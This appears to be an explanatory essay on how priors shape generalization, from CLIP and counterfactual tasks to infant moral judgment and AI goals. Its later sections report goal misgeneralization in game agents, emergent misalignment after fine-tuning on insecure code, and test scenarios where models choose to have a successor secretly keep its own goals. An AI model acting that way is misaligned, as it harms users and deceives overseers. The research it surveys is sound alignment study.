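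Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's pretraining data, but they can estimate how rare a subject is in public sources. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, on deliberately odd programming languages. It found orders of magnitude less public code in these languages than in mainstream ones. The paper declines to claim "formal distributional novelty" and says only that the languages are rare by comparison.

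### Retraining CLIP without drawings

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from hundreds of millions of examples on the web. It recognized objects in sketches and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet, whose pictures are mostly photographs. The sketch tests were designed to be out of distribution for networks trained on ImageNet, but they probably weren't for CLIP, because the web has many drawings. Many researchers still took CLIP's results as evidence of generalization.

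In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this by retraining CLIP. They started with ImageNet and about 200 million captioned images from the web. For each sketch in a test set, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that picture was. This removed 8.3 million images, so the remaining data were no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

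The retrained model got 44.8% accuracy on the sketches, compared with 50.2% before the deletions. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs, would get about 14%. CLIP therefore kept about 85% of its advantage over such a network.

But deleting the closest images doesn't remove their style from the training data. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the training data could still include sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. The researchers noted this and left open whether CLIP was combining what it learned from each.

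Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the style from the training data too. They sorted thousands of images by hand into natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) and ambiguous cases, and used these labels to train classifiers. They trained CLIP on 57 million web images that a classifier had labeled natural with high confidence. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed natural images with renditions.

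| Training data (57 million images each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept only about 45% of its accuracy on them. The classifiers also detected about 11 million renditions in one of the 2023 study's training sets, even after the researchers had removed close matches to six test sets.

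The two results are compatible because they concern different shifts. CLIP can recognize a drawing of a dog without having seen one much like it, as long as it has seen plenty of other drawings. It is much worse at recognizing drawings after seeing almost nothing but photographs. The 45% figure is approximate. The classifier was right about 98% of the images it labeled natural, so about a million images that weren't natural may have stayed in the training data and helped the model. But the filter also discarded ambiguous pictures such as collages, which may have hurt the model.

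### Familiar tasks under rare rules

Retraining a large language model on filtered text is expensive, so researchers have more often changed the test instead. They keep the general procedure for a task but change a condition so that the new version is rare on the web.

Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks. They asked for sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and guitar chords with some strings retuned. They tested GPT-4 and three other models of early 2023. They also checked whether the models understood each change, for example by asking which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. All the models still did much worse on most of the altered tasks, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

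The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. GPT-4 also did best on the retuned guitar when the tuning was a popular one. Both results suggest that the models' performance depended on how often they had seen a particular version of the task. Altered tasks might also be harder in themselves (base 11, for instance, needs an extra digit), but that doesn't easily explain the differences between bases.

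Wu and colleagues did not test people, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) did. Its letter puzzles with shuffled alphabets led to the dispute over whether GPT models fail at analogy or only at counting. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. On the hardest, people got 26% and GPT-4 got 20%.

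In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu let GPT-4 write and run code, and it did about as well as people on analogy puzzles with shuffled alphabets. GPT-4 used code without being told to, and only to look up each letter's position, so it still had to find the analogy itself. This is good evidence that counting was the main obstacle in those puzzles.

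Lewis and Mitchell have another result that counting doesn't explain. In a digit matrix, the digits in a three-by-three grid follow a pattern, and the solver fills in a blank cell. Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with other symbols, or moved the blank from its usual place in the last cell.

| Version | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
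| Blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 47.7% |

Unfamiliar symbols had almost no effect on GPT-4's score, but moving the blank, a change that people hardly noticed, lowered it by 33 points. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions, so it had not misread the grid. When the blank comes last, a model can treat the puzzle as text to continue, which is what it was trained to do in pretraining.

These results come from older models, which mostly answered at once or after brief reasoning. Newer models reason at length. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses Wu and colleagues' addition prompt and prints several responses to 66 + 50 in base 7. One ends with 116, the base-10 answer. Another converts the numbers to 48 and 35, adds them in base 10, and converts 83 back to 146, which is correct. This method works in any base, but it takes extra steps, and the model can make a mistake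 at each one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each of many arithmetic problems, with numbers of up to ten digits. Every model solved every base-10 addition at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of problems, more than in base-10 multiplication. The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt but solved 98% within 32, so it could add in base 7, though unreliably.

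None of those eight was among the strongest models of 2026. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five frontier models on 80 programming problems. The top models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but scores in five esoteric languages were between 0% and 11%. Some of this gap reflects the difficulty of the languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and even simple programs in it are long and hard for people to follow. The coding agents tested a few months later adapted to such languages by metaprogramming, or writing programs that produce other programs. Like the conversion to base 10, this can replace an unfamiliar task with a more familiar one.

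### Two cases in which the prior does the work

For years, neural networks were bad at composition, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni improved this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by changing how they trained an ordinary network. In their test, invented words stand for colored circles or for operations. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", then "dax fep" means three red circles. The learner sees a few examples and then has to carry out new combinations.

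Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on many thousands of small tasks of this sort. Each task had its own randomly generated rules, so a word's meaning in one task was useless in the next. The network had to learn how to work out a new language from examples, which is called meta-learning. The network gave the expected answer about 82% of the time on a language it had not seen, compared with about 81% for people.

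Nothing in the network's design was specific to composition. It acquired that prior in training, from tasks that Lake and Baroni had generated for the purpose. The test language was new to the network but of the same kind as the training languages. On a standard test that required longer outputs than those in training, the network got everything wrong. The study shows that a network can learn to compose without a specialized design, but not that it would learn this from data nobody had designed to teach it.

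He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, built the prior into the machine's memory instead. One of their tasks is to reverse a string, so that 100111 becomes 111001. If a network stores each symbol under its position number, any string longer than those in training contains new position numbers, and the network's training doesn't determine what it should do with them.

He and Wu's machine has counters that it can move forward, move back or reset. To reverse a string, it moves a counter one step forward for each symbol it receives. It then moves the counter back one step at a time, looking up what it recorded when the counter was last at that position. The controller, which makes the decisions, receives only the current symbol and the result of the lookup, not the counter's value. For reversal, only eight situations are possible for the controller, and strings of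 two symbols produce all of them. A string of a million symbols is far outside the training distribution for the machine as a whole, but it produces no situation that is new to the controller.

The counters, the lookup and the decision to hide the counter's value were built in. The controller learned when to move each counter, what to record and what to answer. Every machine trained on strings of up to five symbols learned to reverse much longer ones.

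The researchers also supplied the capacity for a million symbols. During training, each counter returned to its starting point after 2,310 steps, so the machines would confuse symbols that far apart. By He and Wu's formula, they would get about 50% of a million random zeros and ones right, no better than guessing. After training, the researchers replaced the counters with ones that repeat only after 1,062,347 steps and left the controller unchanged. The machines then reversed a million symbols without error.

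Ordinary networks did much worse. He and Wu trained several kinds on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested the runs that had learned those lengths on strings of up to 500. Their own machine still worked in 27 of its 30 runs, while transformers failed in all 19 of theirs. But the prior helps only with tasks that suit it. The machine solved nine of the 15 tasks, and it could not learn even short versions of multiplication, which its counters cannot carry out in step with the input.

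He and Wu also propose that animal brains use a memory like this. They cite evidence of similar cyclic structure in the brains of ten-day-old rats, which have not yet opened their eyes or explored. If they are right, this memory would be an innate prior that contains no particular rule but makes many rules easier to learn. Their simulations show that such a memory could work in a model of neurons, but they don't show that brains use it this way.

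### From success on new cases to a general rule

People often argue that because a model succeeded on new cases, it must have learned the general rule. The argument needs three premises:

1. The test cases were new to the model.
2. The model succeeded because of what it had learned.
3. Only a system that follows the general rule would have succeeded on these cases.

The objection to the premise about novelty is that each test case can be new and still be of a familiar kind. CLIP's training data lacked most of the test sketches but included millions of other drawings. Researchers can answer this objection by retraining a model without that kind of data, if they can afford to. Otherwise, they can make a weaker claim about how rare such cases are.

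Success may also come from a component or tool rather than from learning. He and Wu's machine would have failed on a million symbols without its new counters, and GPT-4 needed a code tool to match people on shuffled alphabets. Researchers can measure how much such a part contributes by removing or replacing it and leaving the rest of the system unchanged, as He and Wu did.

The premise that only the general rule would have worked is the hardest to defend, because many rules fit the same finite set of cases, as in the no-free-lunch theorems. Someone who has added only numbers below 57 has no evidence against the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", a rule that matches addition on those numbers but gives 5 if either number is 57 or more.

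He and Wu saw something similar when they trained machines on binary sums of up to ten symbols. The machines fitted the training data but made mistakes on longer sums. Training on up to twenty symbols nearly removed the problem, and the machines then got at least 99.2% of sums of hundred-bit numbers exactly right.

He and Wu also prove that if a learner's decisions depend on a quantity that keeps growing with the input, such as position, another learner could behave identically on every input up to the training length and differently on a longer one. They show that if the decisions depend only on a fixed, finite set of situations, success up to some finite length guarantees that the learner follows the rule on every input its memory can hold. One can therefore prove the premise for a machine like theirs, but the proof relies on knowing how the machine works, and nobody has that kind of knowledge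 about a large language model.

A partial substitute is to vary something the rule doesn't mention and see whether the answers change. He and Wu let some of their controllers read a step counter, then added a constant to the counter while testing them on short strings. In modular arithmetic, this changed 33% to 55% of the answers, and the controllers' accuracy fell to between 29% and 67% on strings of 500 symbols. Controllers on three other tasks changed almost none of their answers on short strings and stayed exact at 500 symbols.

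Lewis and Mitchell's moved blank is a test of the same type. So is their comparison of answer orders on 18 problems that asked GPT-4 which of two stories was analogous to a third. GPT-4 got 16 right when the correct story came first and 11 when it came second. A model that passes many tests like these has probably learned a rule that agrees with the intended one over the range tested. How far the two rules agree beyond that range depends on the model's priors.

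### Why success is not always recall

A model trained on much of the web can still get answers right without recalling them. For example, Liu and colleagues' models solved every sum of two ten-digit numbers they were given. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs, and large language models train on trillions of words, so their training data can't have contained more than a tiny fraction of the answers. Thirty-two guesses at a number of ten or eleven digits would almost never succeed either, so the models must have computed the sums.

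CLIP's 17.8% on renditions is also far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, although its training data contained hardly any renditions. The more natural images it trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given score, so some of what it learned from photographs carried over to renditions.

Wu and colleagues found signs of both recall and reasoning in the same models. Most scores on the altered tasks were above chance, and models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do well on the altered one, which suggests that both versions draw on a shared ability. But as the numbers in a sum got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, which suggests that it was also using recall.

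Webb and colleagues invented the digit matrices for their original study, so the puzzles could not have been on the web. GPT-3 still outperformed people on them, which is hard to explain as recall. But GPT-4 had trouble when the blank was moved, which shows that a model can solve new puzzles by a method that works only in a narrow format.

It also matters whether the model recalls a method or an answer. A person who multiplies 4,317 by 268 remembers the method from school but has to work out the answer. A model does much the same when it uses a method for converting between bases that it learned from web pages to add two numbers it has never seen together. Finding those pages in its training data would show that the model did not invent the method, but not that it had memorized the answer.

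## Whether human values rest on innate priors

People's values often seem to hold in situations they were never prepared for. Someone whose parents taught them to be kind to the neighbors may later send money to earthquake victims on another continent. Some AI researchers therefore cite people as proof that a learner can acquire values that generalize. How much this proves depends on what was innate. If children are born caring about others, then evolution can build in such a value, but this doesn't show that training can produce it. If children learn to care, their upbringing is evidence of what learning can do, though that learning may still rely on priors that a machine lacks.

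Evidence about core knowledge doesn't establish whether human values rest on innate priors, because knowing how something behaves is different from caring about it. A chick may hatch expecting hidden objects to persist, but that expectation alone wouldn't make it want to stay near one.

### Helpers and hinderers

*Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007) provides the best-known evidence that moral judgment has innate roots. Mitchell uses the same study to show why experiments need controls. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the character that had helped a struggling climber up a hill rather than the one that had pushed the climber down. Infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering.

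Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom took the early appearance of these preferences as support for the view that social evaluation is a biological adaptation. In a passage that Goldman quotes in *Origins of morality puppet show style*, they argued that the infants' choices had one crucial component of real moral judgment, because the infants had never dealt with either character and so were judging how the characters treated somebody else.

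Other laboratories had trouble reproducing such results. In the original study of one version of the experiment, in which a puppet tries to open a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues repeated this version twice with different experimenters in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015) and found no reliable preference either time. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020) retested the 2007 study's finding with older infants and also found no preference.

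Hamlin then led the 37-laboratory replication of the hill experiment through ManyBabies, a project in which many laboratories run the same infant study. Lucca and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The laboratories, on five continents, tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a comparison version, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed significantly from chance, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

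Judging from the percentages, about 300 infants saw the social version, so the margin of error is about six points. The result therefore rules out a preference close to the original, in which 26 of 28 infants chose the helper, and makes even a 60% preference unlikely. Chance alone would very rarely produce the original result, so something other than helping may have influenced the first infants. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) had suggested one possible influence, the climber's bounce at the top of the hill.

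The replication does not rule out that infants can tell helping from hindering. It used one scenario and one measure, and an infant might notice the difference without reaching for the helper. Lucca and colleagues accept that the preference could be weaker than people thought, absent at this age, or slower to develop. They also had to exclude 44% of the infants they tested, which would bias the result if those infants would have chosen differently.

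A successful replication would not have settled the question about values either, because liking a helper is different from wanting to help. Infants may also take helping as a sign of the helper's bond with that particular climber rather than of general kindness, as *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* points out.

### Whether young infants understand helping

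Some psychologists, including Hamlin, think infants have a "moral core", a set of early abilities for understanding and judging how people treat each other. Spelke disagrees. She argues that adults represent helping both as an action aimed at a result in the world and as something done for another individual. In her view, infants under about 10 months can't do this because they can't yet combine their core systems for agents and social beings.

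Spelke gives some evidence for this limit in her *Précis of What Babies Know*. Ten-month-olds who watch two people talking face to face expect them to turn toward each other again after swapping places. Younger infants are no more surprised when one person turns away than when the two face each other. At nine months, infants smile at people who imitate their aimless gestures, but not at people who imitate what they do with objects.

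She therefore looks for simpler explanations of infants' interest in helpers. A helper usually continues the movement the climber was attempting, so infants might like it because it imitates the climber. It also ends the climber's series of failures, which could make it more interesting to look at or touch. Or infants may see it as the more capable character without thinking of it as kind.

Hamlin (2024) replies in *Evidence for core social goal understanding (and, perhaps, core morality)* that infants' choices follow helping, not imitation, when experimenters separate the two. In one study, infants aged 6 to 10 months saw the same pushes while the climber looked either toward the hilltop or away from it. They preferred the character that pushed the climber up when the climber looked toward the top, which made its goal clear, but not when it looked away. In two other studies, infants saw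 one character push the climber up the hill and another make the same movement alone, and they preferred the one that pushed the climber.

Hamlin also cites evidence that infants consider intentions. Eight-month-olds preferred a character that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder. In an experiment by Brandon Woo and Spelke herself, eight-month-olds preferred a character that wrongly believed it was helping over one that helped without knowing it. Even four-month-olds preferred a character that tried to share things equally over one that tried to share unequally, though neither succeeded in handing anything out.

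Spelke thinks that the reasons for these choices remain unclear and that moral evaluation probably develops through learning. In many experiments it appears gradually, with negative judgments often coming before positive ones. She adds that pushing someone uphill is kind if the aim is to help them, but not if the aim is to clear the path. Because the two pushes can look identical and core knowledge builds on perception, she doubts that core knowledge could distinguish them.

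The imitation explanation looks weak if Hamlin's evidence is sound, but the failed replication makes some of that evidence less secure. Hamlin's commentary appeared in June 2024, before the replication came out, and the hill studies that separated helping from imitation used much the same scenario and measure as the replication. The sharing experiments used a different scenario, but they would need replications of a similar size to provide strong evidence. Even a real preference at eight months could be learned, since infants that age have already had eight months of help from other people.

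Jenkin and Markson, in *Learning in the Social Being System*, take a position between the two. They accept that the system for social beings is partly innate but argue, much as Liu and Xu do, that experience changes it far more than it changes the systems for objects or number. For example, infants in Singapore whose caregivers were of another race increasingly preferred faces of the caregiver's race at three, six and nine months. Experience affected which faces they preferred, though their interest in faces may be innate.

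### Innate drives in a brain that learns from scratch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar division central to his account of human motivation in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. Its layout and learning rules are innate, but it starts without useful content and acquires all of it within one lifetime. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its innate circuits produce rewards and trigger reactions such as hunger, pain and flinching.

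On this account, the learning part has inductive biases but few, if any, knowledge priors, and much of what is innate about human values lies in the steering part. But the steering part has no direct way to recognize learned concepts. Evolution could not simply wire in "feel good when a friend admires you", because each brain learns the concept of a friend and encodes it in its own pattern of connections.

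Byrnes answers that the steering part has crude senses of its own, which the learning part can build on. For example, a blow to the face triggers an innate flinch. The learning part then learns to predict the flinch from what came before it, until the sight of an approaching ball is enough to trigger one. Imprinting also combines an innate mechanism with learned content. The chicks in Wood's chambers were born with a drive to follow something but had to learn what to follow.

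Byrnes thinks that people also have innate social drives, which underlie compassion, envy and the wish for approval. He suggests that thinking about another person may briefly and involuntarily produce a faint version of that person's feelings, and that the steering part of the brain responds to this signal. He presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has worked out the circuits involved.

Byrnes's account conflicts with Spelke's less than the phrase "learning from scratch" suggests. She too thinks core knowledge probably depends on hard-wired systems below the cortex, while the cortex holds perceptions and beliefs that experience can change. They disagree more clearly about the hippocampus, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning system. Spelke links it to core knowledge of places and cites signs of innate route planning in animals that have never taken an action.

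### Values that grow from simple rewards

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, starts from the same problem in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Researchers struggle to locate the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network, even when they can inspect every connection. The genome would have to specify where a concept such as death will be in a brain that has not formed yet. Turner infers that the genome can't make people fear death by connecting a detector for thoughts of death to a fear response. This argument differs from the one about the genome's size, because even a much larger genome would not contain the concept's future location.

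Quintin Pope and Turner explain how values might form anyway in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). In one of their examples, a baby tastes juice, and the sugar triggers an innate reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, such as reaching for juice in view. As the child learns more about the world, it can use that knowledge to get juice, for example by turning around to reach juice it remembers seeing. The child now wants juice, not the reward signal, because the reward strengthened thoughts about juice.

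Pope and Turner call such a tendency a shard, a set of learned responses that similar rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in particular contexts. An adult has many shards, which influence decisions together. In this view, human values result from fairly crude rewards acting on a brain that is learning about the world, and are not a complicated set of innate drives.

### What the two accounts share

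Both accounts hold that most of the brain learns its content from scratch, and that the genome supplies rewards and reactions instead of finished values. Both also compare training an AI system with a single human lifetime, not with evolution. In Byrnes's analogy, the genome is like the code a developer writes for a learning system, and growing up is like running that code on data. Evolution corresponds to the developer, as it does in Chollet's account of developer-aware generalization.

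The main disagreement is over how much the innate rewards have to contain. Pope and Turner think that simple rewards can account for much of human values. Byrnes thinks that specific social drives are necessary, and points to psychopaths, some of whom grow up in ordinary families and learn how other people feel but don't care. This is reasonable evidence that upbringing isn't enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the drives, because psychopaths may also learn differently from other people.

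The failed replication is compatible with either account, since innate drives may mature after the first year and learned values take time to form. Firm evidence that four-month-olds judge intentions would be harder for Pope and Turner to explain, because infants that young would have had little time to learn this from simple rewards.

### Using people as evidence about trained systems

In *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment* (2022), Turner and Pope argue that researchers should study how people acquire their values. Every person who cares about others is a general intelligence that acquired this value, largely through learning in Turner and Pope's view. The genome had no access to the learned concepts involved. If human values formed anyway, developers may need only rewards and experiences that lead a system to form good values, without having to specify those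 values exactly or find the right concept inside a network.

This is a fair argument that such a process exists, but it doesn't show that the way current AI systems are trained is similar enough to it. Children depend on other people for years, and mostly grow up among people who can push back when they behave badly. Human upbringing is also unreliable, since it has produced cruel people as well as kind ones. Proof that some learners behave well is therefore not enough for a developer who wants every copy of a system to do so.

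Byrnes draws a more cautious lesson. If an AI system learned as the brain does but lacked social drives, he would not expect it to become kind just because people raised it like a child. He considers giving AI systems something like human social instincts, which would first require finding out how those instincts work. Even then, a system might turn out as badly as some people do. He also considers choosing different drives that keep the system under human control.

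His argument concerns a future kind of AI that learns much as he thinks the brain does, so it applies less directly to language models. Pretraining teaches these models to predict what people write, which gives them a lot of knowledge about human values before anyone rewards them for good behavior. But a psychopath can have that knowledge too. A model that can predict what its developers want might still pursue something else, as happens in some cases of goal misgeneralization.

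Human values don't always hold in new situations either. Pope and Turner note that many people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but would not donate the price of those clothes to save a child far away. They attribute this dependence on context to the situations in which people learned to help. If they are right, the donor who helps distant earthquake victims is a less typical example of human generalization than the person who doesn't.

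## How priors decide which goal a trained system carries into new situations

An AI system's behavior in training usually fits several goals, so the training data alone can't determine which one the system has learned. That also depends on the system's priors. Similarly, a child who shares toys at home may have learned to be kind, to please adults or to avoid a scolding, and all three lead to the same behavior while a parent is watching.

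Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the system does nothing sensible. They consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because a capable system can use its skills to bring about outcomes nobody wanted.

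### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In Langosco and colleagues' training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The reward had been correct, since the agent was only ever rewarded for getting the coin, so a better reward would not have prevented the failure.

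The goal "go to the wall" would also have fitted the training levels, so the researchers tested for it by making the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which means "move right" describes its behavior better. However, the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. It had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions, although both learned from the same experience.

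An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it often, so someone who saw only its raw success rate might wrongly conclude that it was usually looking for the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them in any position. But in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over a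 fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on where the cheese usually was.

Researchers also need a way to tell a wrong goal from a simple malfunction. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path through a new environment:

p(path | an agent pursuing some goal) > p(path | a device following fixed rules)

Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization if the first probability is higher and the reward is low. In a small grid world, their method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to an agent that walked to the goal's old location. It gave a 7% probability to an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from another square. The method requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, which they admit is hard to provide outside such simple worlds.

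### Which goal is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must match the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions. Whether the system learns the other goal then depends mainly on its inductive bias.

Langosco and colleagues expect learners to favor goals that depend on simpler features or that bring reward more often. In one of their games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The researchers compare this to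 human evolution, which selected for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

Sometimes the training data fit more than one goal equally well. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had distinguished seeking lines from seeking yellow objects, so whether this choice was a failure depends on which goal the developer wanted.

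Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects with a particular shape and color. Most agents had one goal object in a first stage of training and another in a second. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between. Nothing in training required consistent choices, but the agents were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

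These agents generally followed shape more than color, while the agent that chose the yellow gem did the opposite. Both experiments used networks that learned from images, so we can't safely assume that neural networks prefer shape. The preference seems to depend on the particular features. In Brown and Young's mazes, the X shape influenced agents most and the color black least.

The order of training also mattered. After the second stage, agents still valued features of their first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new ones. An agent trained on red crosses and then black ones would therefore tend to value crosses and place little value on black. The first stage thus supplied a prior for the second. Brown and Young could predict much of the agents' later behavior from their training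 history with a simple model, though only in these small mazes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models begin their later training with a much larger acquired prior. One result of this is emergent misalignment, which surprised many researchers in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws, the models also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time after this training and never before it.

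Betley and colleagues used two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational did not produce it either, so the flaws alone were not enough. The effect apparently depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had no reason to want it.

Training examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be an assistant that harms people". The broad rule may be easier to learn, although it covers far more behavior and most people would probably expect a model to learn the narrow one. The narrow rule requires the model to behave badly with code and well everywhere else, while the broad rule may require only a shift toward a kind of character the model already learned in pretraining.

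Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task to look for a narrow solution, meaning a model that fit the training data as well as the broad one but behaved clearly better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier to reach, but the search could have missed a narrow one. They also found more direct evidence for the role of priors. They could predict how misaligned the answers to particular test questions would be after narrow training from the models' internal activity on those questions before it. Some of the pattern was therefore present before the models saw the harmful examples.

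*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but calls its explanation contested. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual score can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

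*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of training answers can make a misaligned model seem cured. A few good examples appeared to fix the model almost at once, mostly because they differed in length from the bad ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Narrow training can clearly have broad effects, but claims about their size or permanence need more care.

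### Pretraining as a prior over characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why a model has characters to shift between. On this view, training on examples of an assistant secretly giving users flawed code would make a malicious Assistant more likely, which would affect the model's behavior on every subject.

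Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes an odd case of humanlike behavior in which Claude told Anthropic employees that it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". A developer probably wouldn't train a model to say this, but a human character might. The example supports the idea that models draw on human characters, though it doesn't show that their values come from the same source. Marks and colleagues rely on several kinds of existing evidence. A direct test would change the text about AI in a model's pretraining data and keep its later training the same.

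Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Alignment Pretraining*, comparing four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

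The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, it had to decide whether a successor system should follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
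|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The two sets of documents covered the same scenarios in similar numbers, so training on more text about AI dilemmas can't explain the gap between 51% and 9%. The researchers also varied the wording and the order of the answers. None of the added documents dealt with the "other scenarios", so these check whether the models had only learned the answers to particular dilemmas. But the same AI model wrote both groups of questions in the same format, so the second group tests only modest generalization beyond the first.

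All four models then received identical further training to make them helpful and safe. With a prompt that also encouraged good behavior, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. Apart from chance variation between runs, the difference must have come from pretraining. The researchers could not measure that variation because they could afford only one run per condition.

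After further training, the model pretrained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. This doesn't fit the simple theory that such stories make models bad. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to represent bad behavior more clearly, which would have made it easier for later training to suppress. A prior can therefore affect how a model responds to later training as well as how it behaves at the start.

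Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting well during a long task, and these models were too small to test realistically on long tasks. The good documents gave the models a prior that made good choices more likely, but narrow training on bad examples could still override that prior and cause emergent misalignment.

### How reinforcement learning can favor the grader

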